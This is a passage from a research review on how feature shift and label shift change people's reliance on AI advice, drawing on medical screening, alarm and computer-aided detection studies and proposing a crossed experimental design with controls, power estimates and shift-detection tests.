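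Neither explains the balanced condition well. If a third of those patients had dengue and the AI diagnosed it about as often, participants who learned from its advice should have given more dengue answers, but they gave fewer. The paper describes this fall as a correction of people's neglect of base rates. Their answers did move closer to the rates they had read about, but further from the actual rate among the patients they were judging.

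The evidence for these trends is also weaker than for the overall difference in reliance. The researchers registered their plan before deciding to analyse changes over time, and letting the trends differ between conditions improved the regression's fit only slightly (p = 0.027). The regression has no term for differences between people, so it treats the 240 answers from each participant as independent. If the trend towards or away from dengue was stronger in some participants than in others, the true p-value is probably higher.

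### Alarm studies that keep the base rate at half

Research on alarms often varies how far people can believe an alarm, but this does not always involve label shift, because an experimenter can change an alarm's predictive values without changing the base rate. In every condition of *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, half of the products that participants inspected were faulty. One alarm system had positive and negative predictive values of 0.9. The other had values of 0.7 because it was worse at telling faulty products from sound ones, whereas a change in base rate typically moves the two predictive values in opposite directions.

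Moving the alarm's threshold comes closer to label shift. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a mine-detection task in which half of the trials contained a mine. In one condition, the aid raised 6 false alarms in the 50 trials without a mine and missed 11 of the 50 mines. In the other, it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. It was right in 83% of trials in both conditions. The last column of the next table shows what would have happened if the experimenters had kept the aid with fewer false alarms and put a mine in only 37% of trials.

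| | Few false alarms, mines in 50% of trials | Many false alarms, mines in 50% of trials | Few false alarms, mines in 37% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 87% | 79% | 79% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 88% | 87% |
| Alarms per 100 trials | 45 | 57 | 36 |

The predictive values in the last two columns are nearly identical, so a person who followed them perfectly would respond almost the same way in both cases. But moving the threshold makes alarms more frequent, while lowering the base rate makes them rarer. Someone tired of constant alarms may ignore them for that reason alone, and a label shift towards a rarer outcome would not reproduce this effect. Results from threshold experiments therefore need testing before anyone applies them to label shift.

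Those results also conflict. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which systems prone to false alarms made drivers less likely to act on warnings, and others in which the false-alarm rate made little difference. In its own second experiment, participants ignored the cues whether or not they were reliable. It also mentions a study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

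### Neglecting base rates and missing rare targets

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common an outcome is when estimating its probability. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* illustrates it with breast screening. If 1% of women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, then only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer. Many people, including physicians, give the test's 80% sensitivity as the answer instead. A person who makes this mistake about an AI will keep believing its positive calls after the disease has become rare.

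Experiments on visual search suggest the opposite. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of images. They missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of learning a base rate. In the screening problem, people read the base rate as a number and fail to combine it with the other numbers. In the search task, they see many empty images in a row and come to expect more of them. An experimenter who induces label shift therefore has to decide both what to tell participants about the base rate and what to let them experience, and in the dengue experiment the two conflicted.

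People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching too soon. Eye-tracking studies show that they often stop before looking at the target. They also demand more evidence before saying that a target is present. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, review two simpler explanations that account for only part of the effect: answering too fast and pressing the "absent" key out of habit. The effect persists when experimenters make people slow down and when people can correct a wrong key press.

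Demanding more evidence is not a mistake in itself. In signal detection theory, a standard account of such judgments, each patient gives the doctor an impression of some strength, and she diagnoses the disease if the impression exceeds a threshold. The average impressions from sick and healthy patients lie d′ standard deviations apart. If the base rate is π and both kinds of error are equally bad, she makes the fewest errors by placing her threshold above the midpoint between the two averages by

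ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′

The doctor in the A/B example catches 80% of sick patients and clears 80% of healthy ones, so her d′ is about 1.68. At a base rate of 50%, the best threshold is at the midpoint. At 10%, it is 1.3 standard deviations higher. With that threshold, she would classify 92% of patients correctly instead of 80%, but would catch only 32% of the sick. This is a problem if a missed case is worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

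The AI does not adapt in this way, since label shift leaves its sensitivity unchanged. The calculations in earlier sections also held the doctor's sensitivity fixed, but the search experiments suggest that this is unrealistic. If she moved her threshold half as far as she should to minimize errors, she would catch 57% of sick patients and clear 93% of healthy ones. When she disagreed with a positive call from the AI, the AI would be right 27% of the time, up from 17% if she had not adapted. When they disagree, she should still usually choose the healthy diagnosis, but the AI's positive calls now deserve more attention.

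Her adaptation also complicates the measurement of reliance. Suppose she accepts 30% of the AI's positive calls and 70% of its negative calls when they contradict her first answer. Her RAIR is 50% when half of the patients are sick. If the base rate falls to 10% and her own error rates stay the same, her RAIR rises to 66%, because most of her mistakes that the AI can correct are now false alarms. If she instead moves her threshold half as far as she should at this lower base rate, her RAIR is 54%. Because RAIR changes across these cases while her willingness to accept each kind of advice stays the same, an experiment on label shift should report reliance separately for positive and negative advice.

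### Whether trained readers miss rare cancers

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect among breast-cancer specialists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. According to a news summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Readers missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and found cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

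The clinic and the review session differed in more than prevalence. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because readers should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real. The false-positive rate was lower in the clinic, as expected if readers used a higher threshold there, but the difference was not significant. Time pressure or interruptions could also have made the task harder in the clinic.

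Other clinical studies have found no effect of prevalence. In one that Kunar and colleagues cite, David Gur and colleagues varied how common a range of chest abnormalities was and found little change in the area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well a reader separates sick from healthy patients across all possible thresholds. A reader who only raised her threshold for reporting a finding would miss more cases without changing this area. The result is therefore evidence against large losses from ending a search early, but it hardly bears on whether readers become more reluctant to report a finding.

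### Computer detection at low prevalence

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas in a medical image. Experiments with CAD come closest to holding an aid fixed while varying the base rate, although they usually simulate the marks instead of running a trained model. They mainly examine whether people overlook targets that the system has not marked. *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) found that untrained observers looking for a letter T among letter Ls missed unmarked targets more often than marked ones.

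Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, also varied the base rate. When simple marks appeared along with the image, people missed more of the unmarked targets than without CAD, and this increase was larger when targets were rare. An interactive system, which showed its assessment only for places where the participant clicked, caused no such increase. As Kunar points out, the researchers compared each system with no CAD, not with the other system, so the study does not establish which is better.

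Kunar and colleagues trained people without medical experience to find masses in real mammograms. When participants searched for one particular cancer at low prevalence, correct marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) reduced misses, but they missed a large proportion of cancers when the marks were wrong. When they searched for a range of masses, wrong marks increased both misses and false alarms, but participants with CAD did not miss significantly more masses at low prevalence than at high prevalence.

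This seems at odds with the results of Drew and colleagues. Differences between the tasks may explain the discrepancy, since people who searched for a range of masses also raised more false alarms and may have been less inclined to say that an image was clear. It is also possible that when targets are rare, people miss more of the unmarked ones, but correct marks help them find enough of the others to keep the overall miss rate steady.

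People who miss a larger share of unmarked cancers do not necessarily judge the system worse. Kunar's experiment shows why. In each condition, participants saw 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of these 100, 60 had a mark on the cancer, 20 had a mark in the wrong place and 20 had no mark. Of the 900 images without cancer, 225 had a mark. The next table compares this with a hypothetical version in which half of the images contain a cancer and the system behaves the same way.

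| Per 1,000 mammograms | Cancer in 10% of images | Cancer in 50% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a mark | 305 | 525 |
| Marked images in which the mark is on a cancer | 20% | 57% |
| Images without a mark | 695 | 475 |
| Unmarked images that contain a cancer | 3% | 21% |

An unmarked image is much safer to skip when cancer is rare. If people missed 30% of the cancers in unmarked images at high prevalence and 60% at low prevalence, the number missed would still fall from 30 to 12 per 1,000 images. A radiologist has good reason to worry about the 60%, because each of those cancers matters as much as before. But as a measure of reliance, the 60% figure mixes a reasonable response to a lower base rate with too much trust in the system.

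Even 10% is far above the rate in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. At that rate, an experiment would need nearly 30,000 images to include 100 cancers. The experiments also compare separate conditions with different base rates, so they measure how people behave when targets are rare or common, but not how they react when the base rate changes after they have become familiar with an aid.

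CAD research also shows that the two-step procedure used to measure reliance can change how people respond to advice. Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers, with no increase in false alarms, when the marks appeared only after they had searched the image themselves. She also cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image on their first search if they knew that marks would follow. A first answer given in expectation of help may therefore be worse than the answer the same person would give alone, and RAIR counts the extra mistakes as chances for the AI to correct them.

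## Telling the two apart in one experiment

If doctors in an experiment accept an AI's advice less often after a shift, the cause could be unfamiliar patients or a new base rate. But the AI could also be less accurate, the patients could be harder for the doctors themselves, or the AI could now give one answer far more often than the other. The experiments described so far don't rule out several of these explanations. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, both the AI and unaided people did worse on young defendants. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, the two models gave different mixes of answers about different patients.

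An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing four conditions in the same task: feature shift alone, label shift alone, both, and neither. Literature searches found no such experiment, though one may exist. Lai and colleagues noted in 2022 that studies of people working with AI had rarely examined distribution shift of any kind.

Two studies come fairly close to separating feature shift from label shift in one experiment. *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021) reports a two-by-two experiment on feature shift, but it crossed two ways of representing images with two ways of browsing them. Participants tried to identify what had changed in a set of images and received no advice to accept or reject. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read old screening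 mammograms, half of them with cancer, first without an AI and then, after a six-week break, with one. The radiologists used the AI only at this high prevalence, so the study cannot show whether the AI's influence depends on prevalence. It also did not vary how similar the images were to the AI's training data.

### Rival explanations

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, offer simple models of two of the rival explanations. A judge sees an algorithm's risk score for some defendants, and when the score contradicts her own decision she follows it with probability J. This probability changes with experience:

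J for the next case = b − f(s)

Here b is her starting point, f is an increasing function, and s is a share of the cases she has seen so far. In the "low trust" model, s is the share in which the algorithm was wrong. In the "capacity constraint" model, s is the share in which the algorithm predicted high risk, because she can act on only a limited number of warnings.

The two models make different predictions for the A/B example. Feature shift raises the AI's error rate from 12% to 20% and leaves its positive calls at 50% of cases. The low-trust model predicts that the judge will then follow the AI less, while the capacity model predicts no change. Label shift leaves the error rate at 12% and reduces positive calls to 20% of cases. The low-trust model then predicts no change, while the capacity model predicts that she will follow the AI more. Raji and Liu support the models with theory and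 simulation, not new observations of judges. Both models use a single J for all advice, so neither can describe someone who responds sensibly to label shift by accepting fewer positive calls and more negative ones.

There is better evidence that accuracy affects trust than that the mix of answers does. In large randomised experiments, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that both the accuracy people read about and the accuracy they observed affected their trust, measured partly by how often they switched to the model's answer. In the mine-detection task described earlier, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found no difference in trust between an aid with few false alarms and one with many. But those aids raised 45 and 57 alarms per 100 trials, a much smaller difference than a fall from 50 to 20.

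### Crossing the two shifts

The researcher sorts a pool of patients into four cells by group and diagnosis. She trains the AI on the original mix, then draws test patients at random from each cell. The four conditions differ only in how many patients come from each cell.

| Patients per 1,000 | Unshifted | Feature shift | Label shift | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, sick | 450 | 250 | 90 | 50 |
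| Group A, healthy | 450 | 250 | 810 | 450 |
| Group B, sick | 50 | 250 | 10 | 50 |
| Group B, healthy | 50 | 250 | 90 | 450 |

To see why this gives pure shifts, write v for the group and w for everything else the AI takes as input, such as symptoms and the X-ray. The inputs x are then v and w together, and

p(v,w,y) = p(v,y) p(w|v,y)

Drawing at random within each cell keeps p(w|v,y) fixed, so only p(v,y) can change. The chance of disease given all the inputs is

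p(y|v,w) = p(w|v,y) p(y|v) / p(w|v)

where p(w|v) is the sum of the numerator over the outcomes. In the feature-shift condition, half of each group is still sick. Since p(y|v) has not changed, nothing on the right has changed either, and p(y|x) stays fixed. For label shift, the relevant quantity is

p(v,w|y) = p(w|v,y) p(v|y)

Group B still makes up 10% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so p(v|y) stays fixed and so does p(x|y).

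Participants must be able to see which group each case belongs to, and the AI must take the group as an input. The group should also be independent of the outcome in the training data. Otherwise, changing the size of group B would also change the base rate of disease, and vice versa, so the researcher could not vary either one alone. Age is rarely independent of disease in hospital records, but she can make it so by drawing the training cases with the weights in the first column. Even when group and disease are independent, the same symptoms can be stronger evidence of disease in one group than in the other, which is why an AI trained mostly on group A can do badly on group B.

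In the combined condition, the AI correctly identifies 80 of 100 sick patients and 720 of 900 healthy ones. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as after feature shift alone. Of its 260 positive calls, 80 are right, so its positive predictive value is about 31%. Its negative predictive value is about 97% (720 of 740).

This condition meets neither definition, because p(y|v) has fallen and p(v|y) has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou call it sparse joint shift in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022). The joint distribution of the outcome and a few features changes, while the distribution of the remaining features given the outcome and those few stays the same. Their example is a company whose customers become more likely to leave in some American states and less likely in others. Label shift is a special case, as is feature shift driven by only a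 few features, so one definition covers the whole table.

The combined condition still differs from the feature-shift condition by a pure label shift, since group B makes up half of the sick and half of the healthy in both. It differs from the label-shift condition by a pure feature shift, since 10% of each group is sick in both. The base rate has no effect on accuracy, which is 88% in both conditions where group B is rare and 80% in both where it is common. With a real model, keeping accuracy independent of the base rate would require setting a separate threshold for each group at the point where sensitivity equals specificity.

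Combining the shifts could also reveal a mistake that participants wouldn't make under either shift alone. Positive calls are right 50% of the time in group A and 21% in group B, the same as after label shift alone. But participants now see many more group B patients, and many more errors about them. They might conclude that false alarms happen only in group B and keep trusting positive calls about group A, even though half of those are wrong.

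### Controls for accuracy, difficulty and knowledge

One control keeps the unshifted mix of patients but lowers the AI's accuracy to its level after the feature shift. The researcher reverses 80 of the 880 correct calls per 1,000, 40 positive and 40 negative. Accuracy and both predictive values fall to 80%, and half of the calls are still positive. If people rely on this AI as much as on the one in the feature-shift condition, lower accuracy is enough to explain their response to feature shift.

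However, reversing calls at random may provoke too strong a reaction. Some of the errors would fall on patients whose diagnosis is obvious, and Lu and Yin's experiments suggest that people react most strongly when an AI contradicts an answer they are sure of. A weaker model trained on fewer patients from the same mix would make more natural mistakes, but its accuracy would need to be 80%.

Each of the four conditions also needs participants who judge the patients without advice. Their answers show whether group B is harder for people to judge and how often people match the AI's answers by coincidence. The rate of coincidental matches may differ between groups A and B, since Byun and Wilder found the relation between human and AI judgments hard to predict on a new topic.

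The base rate affects unaided judgments too. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers inserted fake targets into a simulated screening task to make targets seem more common. People found more of the targets and became more willing to say one was present, and in the second experiment false alarms almost tripled. First answers in the two-step procedure cannot replace the unaided group, because advice on earlier patients may already have influenced those answers, as may have happened in the dengue experiment. Participants should also state how confident they are in each first answer. *Why not both?* (2023) found that people's self-confidence strongly affected their joint accuracy with an AI, and warns against analyses that leave it out.

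A third control corrects the AI for the new base rate. After the label shift, correcting with the odds rule lowers the stated risk of every positive call to 50% or less, so an AI that reported only its most likely diagnosis would make no clear positive calls. Both versions of the AI should therefore show the same calls with a stated risk beside each, so that only the risk differs. If people stop overrating positive calls when they see the corrected risk, the uncorrected risk had misled them. If the correction changes nothing, the stated risk had little influence.

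Finally, the researcher can tell half of the participants in each condition how many patients in the block are sick. If label shift harms only the participants who aren't told, the difficulty is in discovering the base rate. If it harms both halves equally, people probably can't work out what the base rate implies for the AI's calls. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that people who knew an aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more, which is a reason to analyze the two halves separately.

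The information participants read has to describe the cases they judge. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports that participants judged skin lesions cancerous much more often than benign, although the training had told them that one in five Americans develops skin cancer. The paper treats that figure as a sign of low prevalence. But a lifetime risk is a poor guide to how many of the lesions in an experiment are cancerous, so participants may have been right to ignore it.

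### Single cases and blocks of cases

An experimenter can mix familiar and unfamiliar patients at random and compare how the same person treats each, as Liu and colleagues did, because each patient either belongs to group B or does not. Base rates can't be mixed this way because a base rate describes a series of patients. If the experimenter shuffled 30 patients from a block where 10% are sick with 30 from a block where half are sick, participants would see 60 patients of whom 30% are sick. She could attach a base rate to single cases by naming each patient's hospital, but the hospital would then be a feature that predicts the disease.

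Mixing cases also has a drawback when people carry lessons from one case to the next. Suppose the AI's errors on group B reduce the rate at which people switch to its answer from 60% to 40% in group B and, because distrust spreads, from 60% to 50% in group A. Comparing the two groups within the session would show a difference of 10 percentage points, half of the real fall in group B. Experiments on feature shift therefore also need separate sets of participants, some who see group B cases rarely and others who see them often.

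Raji and Liu describe a similar problem in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. To be consistent across cases, the judge might have ignored the scores altogether. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use. It shows that randomising single decisions biases estimates if people become more compliant, more fatigued or better calibrated with exposure. Assigning each person to one condition throughout avoids the bias but makes the estimates less precise.

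Other researchers have assigned each person to a single condition for the same reason. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) used this design because people adjust their trust to past performance. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), each participant spent 50 trials with an AI whose confidence was reasonable, too high, too low or reversed, and had to discover this from feedback. People also have to learn a base rate over many trials. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* instead gave each participant both models in random order, which needs fewer participants but lets experience with one model affect reliance on the other.

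Wang and Baiocchi also propose starting and stopping assistance at different times for different people. They studied the presence of assistance, not distribution shift, but the same design can be applied to shift. Everyone could begin with unshifted patients, with the shift starting at trial 21 for some participants and trial 41 for others. At trial 41, all participants would judge the same patient with the same advice, so the difference between the early and late starters would be the effect of 20 trials' experience of the shift. A label shift should not affect how people judge its first patient, because they have not yet seen anything unusual, whereas a feature shift can make someone cautious as soon as they see a patient from group B.

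After the shifted block, everyone should judge the same patients with the same advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses this structure. It varies whether the AI gives advice on the first six tasks, then measures how readily people accept identical advice on the last two. Two tasks would be too few here because the test has to cover positive and negative calls in both groups. It should still be short and give no feedback, or participants will start to learn its base rate.

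### Few positive calls, and fewer that reveal anything

If 10% of 60 patients are sick, the AI makes about 12 positive calls, and only about 5 are right. In most of those 5 cases, the participant has already given the same answer and has no reason to switch, so the case can't be used to measure reliance. The next table shows how many disagreements to expect per participant if people diagnose 80% of patients correctly and their errors are unrelated to the AI's.

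| Expected disagreements in 60 trials | Unshifted | Feature shift | Label shift | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's call is positive and right | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| AI's call is positive and wrong | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| AI's call is negative and right | 5.3 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| AI's call is negative and wrong | 2.9 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

After label shift, a RAIR for positive calls would be based on one case per person on average, and about a third of participants would have none. A better main measure is how often people switch to the AI's positive call when it contradicts their initial answer, whether or not the AI is right. This measure has about six cases per person after label shift and eight without a shift.

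The number of participants required depends on how much people's switching rates differ. Suppose the average switching rate falls from 50% to 40% after label shift, and individuals' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 110 people in each of the two conditions. Using only the correct positive calls would raise this to at least 240 per condition. More trials per person would reduce the number needed, but not below 63 per condition.

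Testing whether label shift has a different effect when group B is common requires more participants, because the comparison involves all four conditions. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects would require about 200 people per condition, not counting the controls. This is feasible online, where Liu and colleagues recruited 216 people per group, but barely feasible with radiologists.

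### Checking that the intended shift occurred

The researcher knows each patient's group and diagnosis, so she can count the four cells directly. She also needs to check the other inputs, because a sampling mistake could have changed them. One common check is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and see whether it beats chance on cases it has not seen. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found that running a statistical test on the outputs of a previously trained classifier worked best for detecting shifts. It also found that classifiers trained to tell old cases from new ones were useful for describing what had changed.

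Neither check on the inputs identifies the type of shift. With equal numbers of old and new patients, guessing that every patient from group B was new would be right 70% of the time after the feature shift, and guessing that every patient with a negative AI call was new would be right 65% of the time after the label shift. A test on the AI's calls alone would miss the feature shift, because half of the calls remain positive.

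Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, test four distributions separately, and the combination of results distinguishes the conditions:

| Should the test find a change from the unshifted condition? | Inputs | Outcomes | Inputs within each outcome | Outcomes given inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature shift | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Label shift | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
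| Combined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors added | No | No | No | No |

The test of p(x|y) compares the inputs of old and new patients who have the same diagnosis. It shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the sick patients and, separately, among the healthy ones. If the inputs differ more under the real labels than under nearly all of the shuffled ones, p(x|y) has probably changed. The test of p(y|x) estimates each patient's chance of disease from the inputs, then replaces the new patients' diagnoses with random draws from that estimate. If the real diagnoses look different from the draws, p(y|x) has probably changed, but a poor estimate can cause a false alarm.

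Maia Polo and colleagues tried the method on images and product reviews, changing only how common each class was. Unless the change was small, the tests detected a change in every quantity except the inputs within each class, as in the label-shift row. The researchers also mixed digits from a postal collection into a standard set of handwritten digits. There the tests detected changes in the inputs, both overall and within each class, but no clear change in the other two quantities, as in the feature-shift row.

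A test may find nothing because it has too little data. The paper's simulations mostly drew 2,500 training and 2,500 test cases from each distribution, so the researcher should run these tests on large samples drawn with her procedure rather than on the 60 patients that one participant sees. Because the feature shift changes the share of group B among both the sick and the healthy, she should also repeat the comparison within each of the four cells, where no condition should show a change.

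The same method measures the size of each shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence is 0.51 for the feature shift, 0.37 for the label shift, and 0.88, their sum, for the combined condition. For the label shift to match the feature shift, the base rate would have to be below 5%, or about three sick patients in 60 trials. Nobody knows whether equal divergences would feel equally large to a participant, so a difference in the size of the two effects would be weak evidence that the type of shift matters, and the pattern of the effects is more informative.

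The experiment should also check what participants perceived. They can estimate what share of patients were sick and what share came from group B. They could also list up to five suspected sources of shift, as people did in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*. These questions should come at the end, because asking earlier would alert participants to the change.

### What each explanation predicts

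The overall rate of switching can change after a feature shift even if people's behaviour does not, just as RAIR can after a label shift. Someone who accepts 70% of the advice that contradicts them in group A and 40% in group B switches in 66% of all disagreements before the shift and 52% afterwards, because more of the disagreements now involve group B. The researcher therefore has to report switching separately for each group, as well as for positive and negative calls.

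Alarm research offers two other measures. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* uses the shares of an aid's "present" and "absent" calls that people confirm, calculated separately. These are simple but include coincidental agreement. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* measures how far a positive or negative call moves people's threshold for reporting a fault, compared with when they work alone. After a label shift, the comparison threshold should come from the unaided group at the same base rate, because the threshold moves with the base rate even without an AI.

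The main explanations predict different patterns of switching:

| If people respond mainly to | After feature shift | After label shift |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's overall accuracy | Less switching in both groups, as when errors are added | No change |
| Visibly unfamiliar patients | Less switching in group B, from the first few patients | No change |
| How often each kind of call has proved right | Slightly less switching to both kinds of call | Less switching to positive calls and more to negative ones, growing over the block |
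| The number of positive calls | No change | More switching to positive calls |
| Their own difficulty | More switching in group B, if those patients are harder for people | No change, unless the base rate alters their confidence |

No control condition can change only the mix of the AI's answers, because the mix also limits its accuracy. If half of the patients are sick and the AI calls only 20% of patients positive, the sick patients it misses make up at least 30% of all patients, so its accuracy cannot exceed 70%. Positive calls become rarer after the label shift, so alarm fatigue cannot explain why people would accept fewer of them. Suspicion of an AI that keeps giving the same answer would make people doubt its negative calls, whereas learning from the outcomes would make people trust those calls more.

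In the combined condition, the researcher should compare odds rather than percentages. The feature shift lowers the positive predictive value by 8 percentage points when half of the patients are sick and by 14 when 10% are, but it multiplies the odds that a positive call is right by 0.55 in both cases. On the percentage scale, people who adjusted perfectly for both shifts could therefore seem to react to the combination itself as well as to each shift. If participants blame group B for the false alarms, their switching to positive calls in group A should fall less than it does after label shift alone.

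Measures that combine willingness to follow the AI with the ability to judge its advice can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people's rate of appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as the interface became richer, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. The rate rose because they followed the AI more often and it was right in 75% of cases. After label shift, accepting more negative calls would raise the rate in the same way. To show that people have become better at judging a given kind of call, the researcher has to find a larger difference between how often they switch to the AI's answer when it is right and how often they do so when it is wrong.

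The claim that the two shifts affect reliance differently gives two predictions. Label shift should reduce switching to positive calls, relative to negative ones, more than feature shift does, and feature shift should reduce switching in group B, relative to group A, more than label shift does. The claim would be wrong if the two shifts changed each gap by about the same amount. To show this, the researcher would have to choose a margin in advance, such as 10 percentage points, and find that the whole confidence interval for the difference between the shifts lies inside it for each gap, because a non-significant difference would not be enough. This takes about 150 people per condition under the assumptions above, if the gap between positive and negative calls also varies between people by 20 points.

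The claim would also fail if feature shift reduced reliance in both groups by exactly as much as the added errors did, and label shift did not change reliance at all. The two conditions would then produce different results only because feature shift made the AI less accurate, and people would be ignoring both the group and the type of call.

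## What helps users under each shift

If the two shifts affect users differently, they should also call for different kinds of help. The table shows how often two rules that suited the doctor in the A/B example lead to the right diagnosis before and after each shift. One rule is to follow the AI except in group B, and the other is to accept a positive diagnosis only when she and the AI both give it.

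| | Before any shift | After feature shift | After label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 88% | 80% | 88% |
| Follow the AI except in group B | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Accept a positive diagnosis only if both give it | 84% | 80% | 95% |

The doctor can use the first rule only if she knows which patients are unfamiliar to the AI. Compared with always following the AI, this rule gains 5 percentage points after the feature shift but only 1 after the label shift. She needs the new base rate to know when the second rule applies. That rule gains 7 points after the label shift and nothing after the feature shift. An experiment could give people each kind of information under each shift and test whether it helps mainly under the expected shift. Literature searches found no such experiment, but researchers have tested several of the remedies separately.

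### Scoring how unusual a case is

An out-of-distribution score measures how far a new input lies from the training data. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) computed this score for three medical models and showed it to users. The models classified skin lesions from photographs, lung sounds from recordings, and Parkinson's disease from phone movements.

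One of their methods uses the Mahalanobis distance. A neural network turns each input x into lists of numbers, one list per layer. For a given layer, call this list f(x). The method first finds the average list μ_c for the training cases in each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers usually vary together. The distance from a new input to a class is then

D_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

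and the score for the layer depends on the smallest of these distances. Dividing by the usual variation means that a difference of 3 counts for a lot in a number that rarely moves by more than 1, and for little in one that often moves by 10. A second method, based on Gram matrices, records the range of correlations between the network's features for each class, and scores a new input by how far its own correlations fall outside the range for the class the model predicts.

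Neither number means much to a patient, so Park and colleagues converted it to a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. They set a threshold that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Inputs that pass score between 90 and 100, and the rest score between 0 and 90. The name could mislead users, because the score measures how familiar the input is. A typical photograph of a lesion that could equally well be harmless or malignant might score 98, and a user could easily read this as a 98% chance that the diagnosis is right.

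The threshold also flags one in 20 familiar inputs as unusual. If only one input in 100 is unfamiliar, even a detector that catches every unfamiliar input will give about five false warnings for every true one. The positive predictive value of a warning therefore also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

The detectors worked well on inputs unrelated to the task. The skin model diagnosed every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, but the Mahalanobis method flagged all the faces and the Gram method flagged 95%. On a different collection of skin lesions, where the model's accuracy was 74% instead of 92%, the Mahalanobis method flagged only 10% of images and the Gram method 26%. Both methods flag 5% of familiar images anyway, so the Mahalanobis method barely detected the change. Both did better on lung sounds from another stethoscope (46% and 42%) and on a second set of movement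 data (at least 98%).

Park and colleagues label these three collections "covariate/label shift", so the results do not show how well the methods detect either shift alone. The second skin collection was also an earlier version of the one used for training, and many of its images may not have been unusual. The weaker results are still more relevant to a new clinic, because its patients will usually resemble the old ones more than a face resembles a skin lesion.

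### What the scores did to trust

In the user study, 192 people recruited online saw 24 hypothetical results from the three models, half of them with a confidence score. (The reported numbers of men and women add up to 222, which the paper does not explain.) The interface listed each model's accuracy as 90%. For each result, participants said how much they trusted it and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

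High scores raised trust and low scores reduced it. The effect sizes, on a scale where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large, were 0.48 for familiar inputs and 0.32 for unfamiliar ones. Effects on willingness to make a decision were smaller, at 0.20 and 0.16. Participants also learned something about the inputs. When they were asked to pick the examples the model would be confident about, their choices overlapped with the correct ones by 64% to 75%, depending on the type of data.

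The participants' answers had no consequences for anyone's health, and the study did not measure whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The scores also always suited the input, so participants never saw a shifted image with a high score. The detectors described above would give high scores to at least 74% of images from the second skin collection. High scores affected trust more than low scores did, so a detector that misses a subtle feature shift could leave users more trusting than if they had seen no score.

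### Warnings and endorsements

A warning might be easier to use than a score. *Warnings and Endorsements* (DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) studied people who could adjust an AI's numerical predictions for both inliers, which resembled the training data, and outliers, which did not. Suppose the AI's predictions are 2 units too low for inliers and 10 too low for outliers. Someone who adds 6 to every prediction will be off by 4 each time, even though the average adjustment is right.

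People made roughly this mistake. Participants who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind. Apparently, people can learn how much to adjust when the same adjustment suits every case, but struggle when two kinds of case need different adjustments. The doctor has the same difficulty when she has to treat groups A and B differently.

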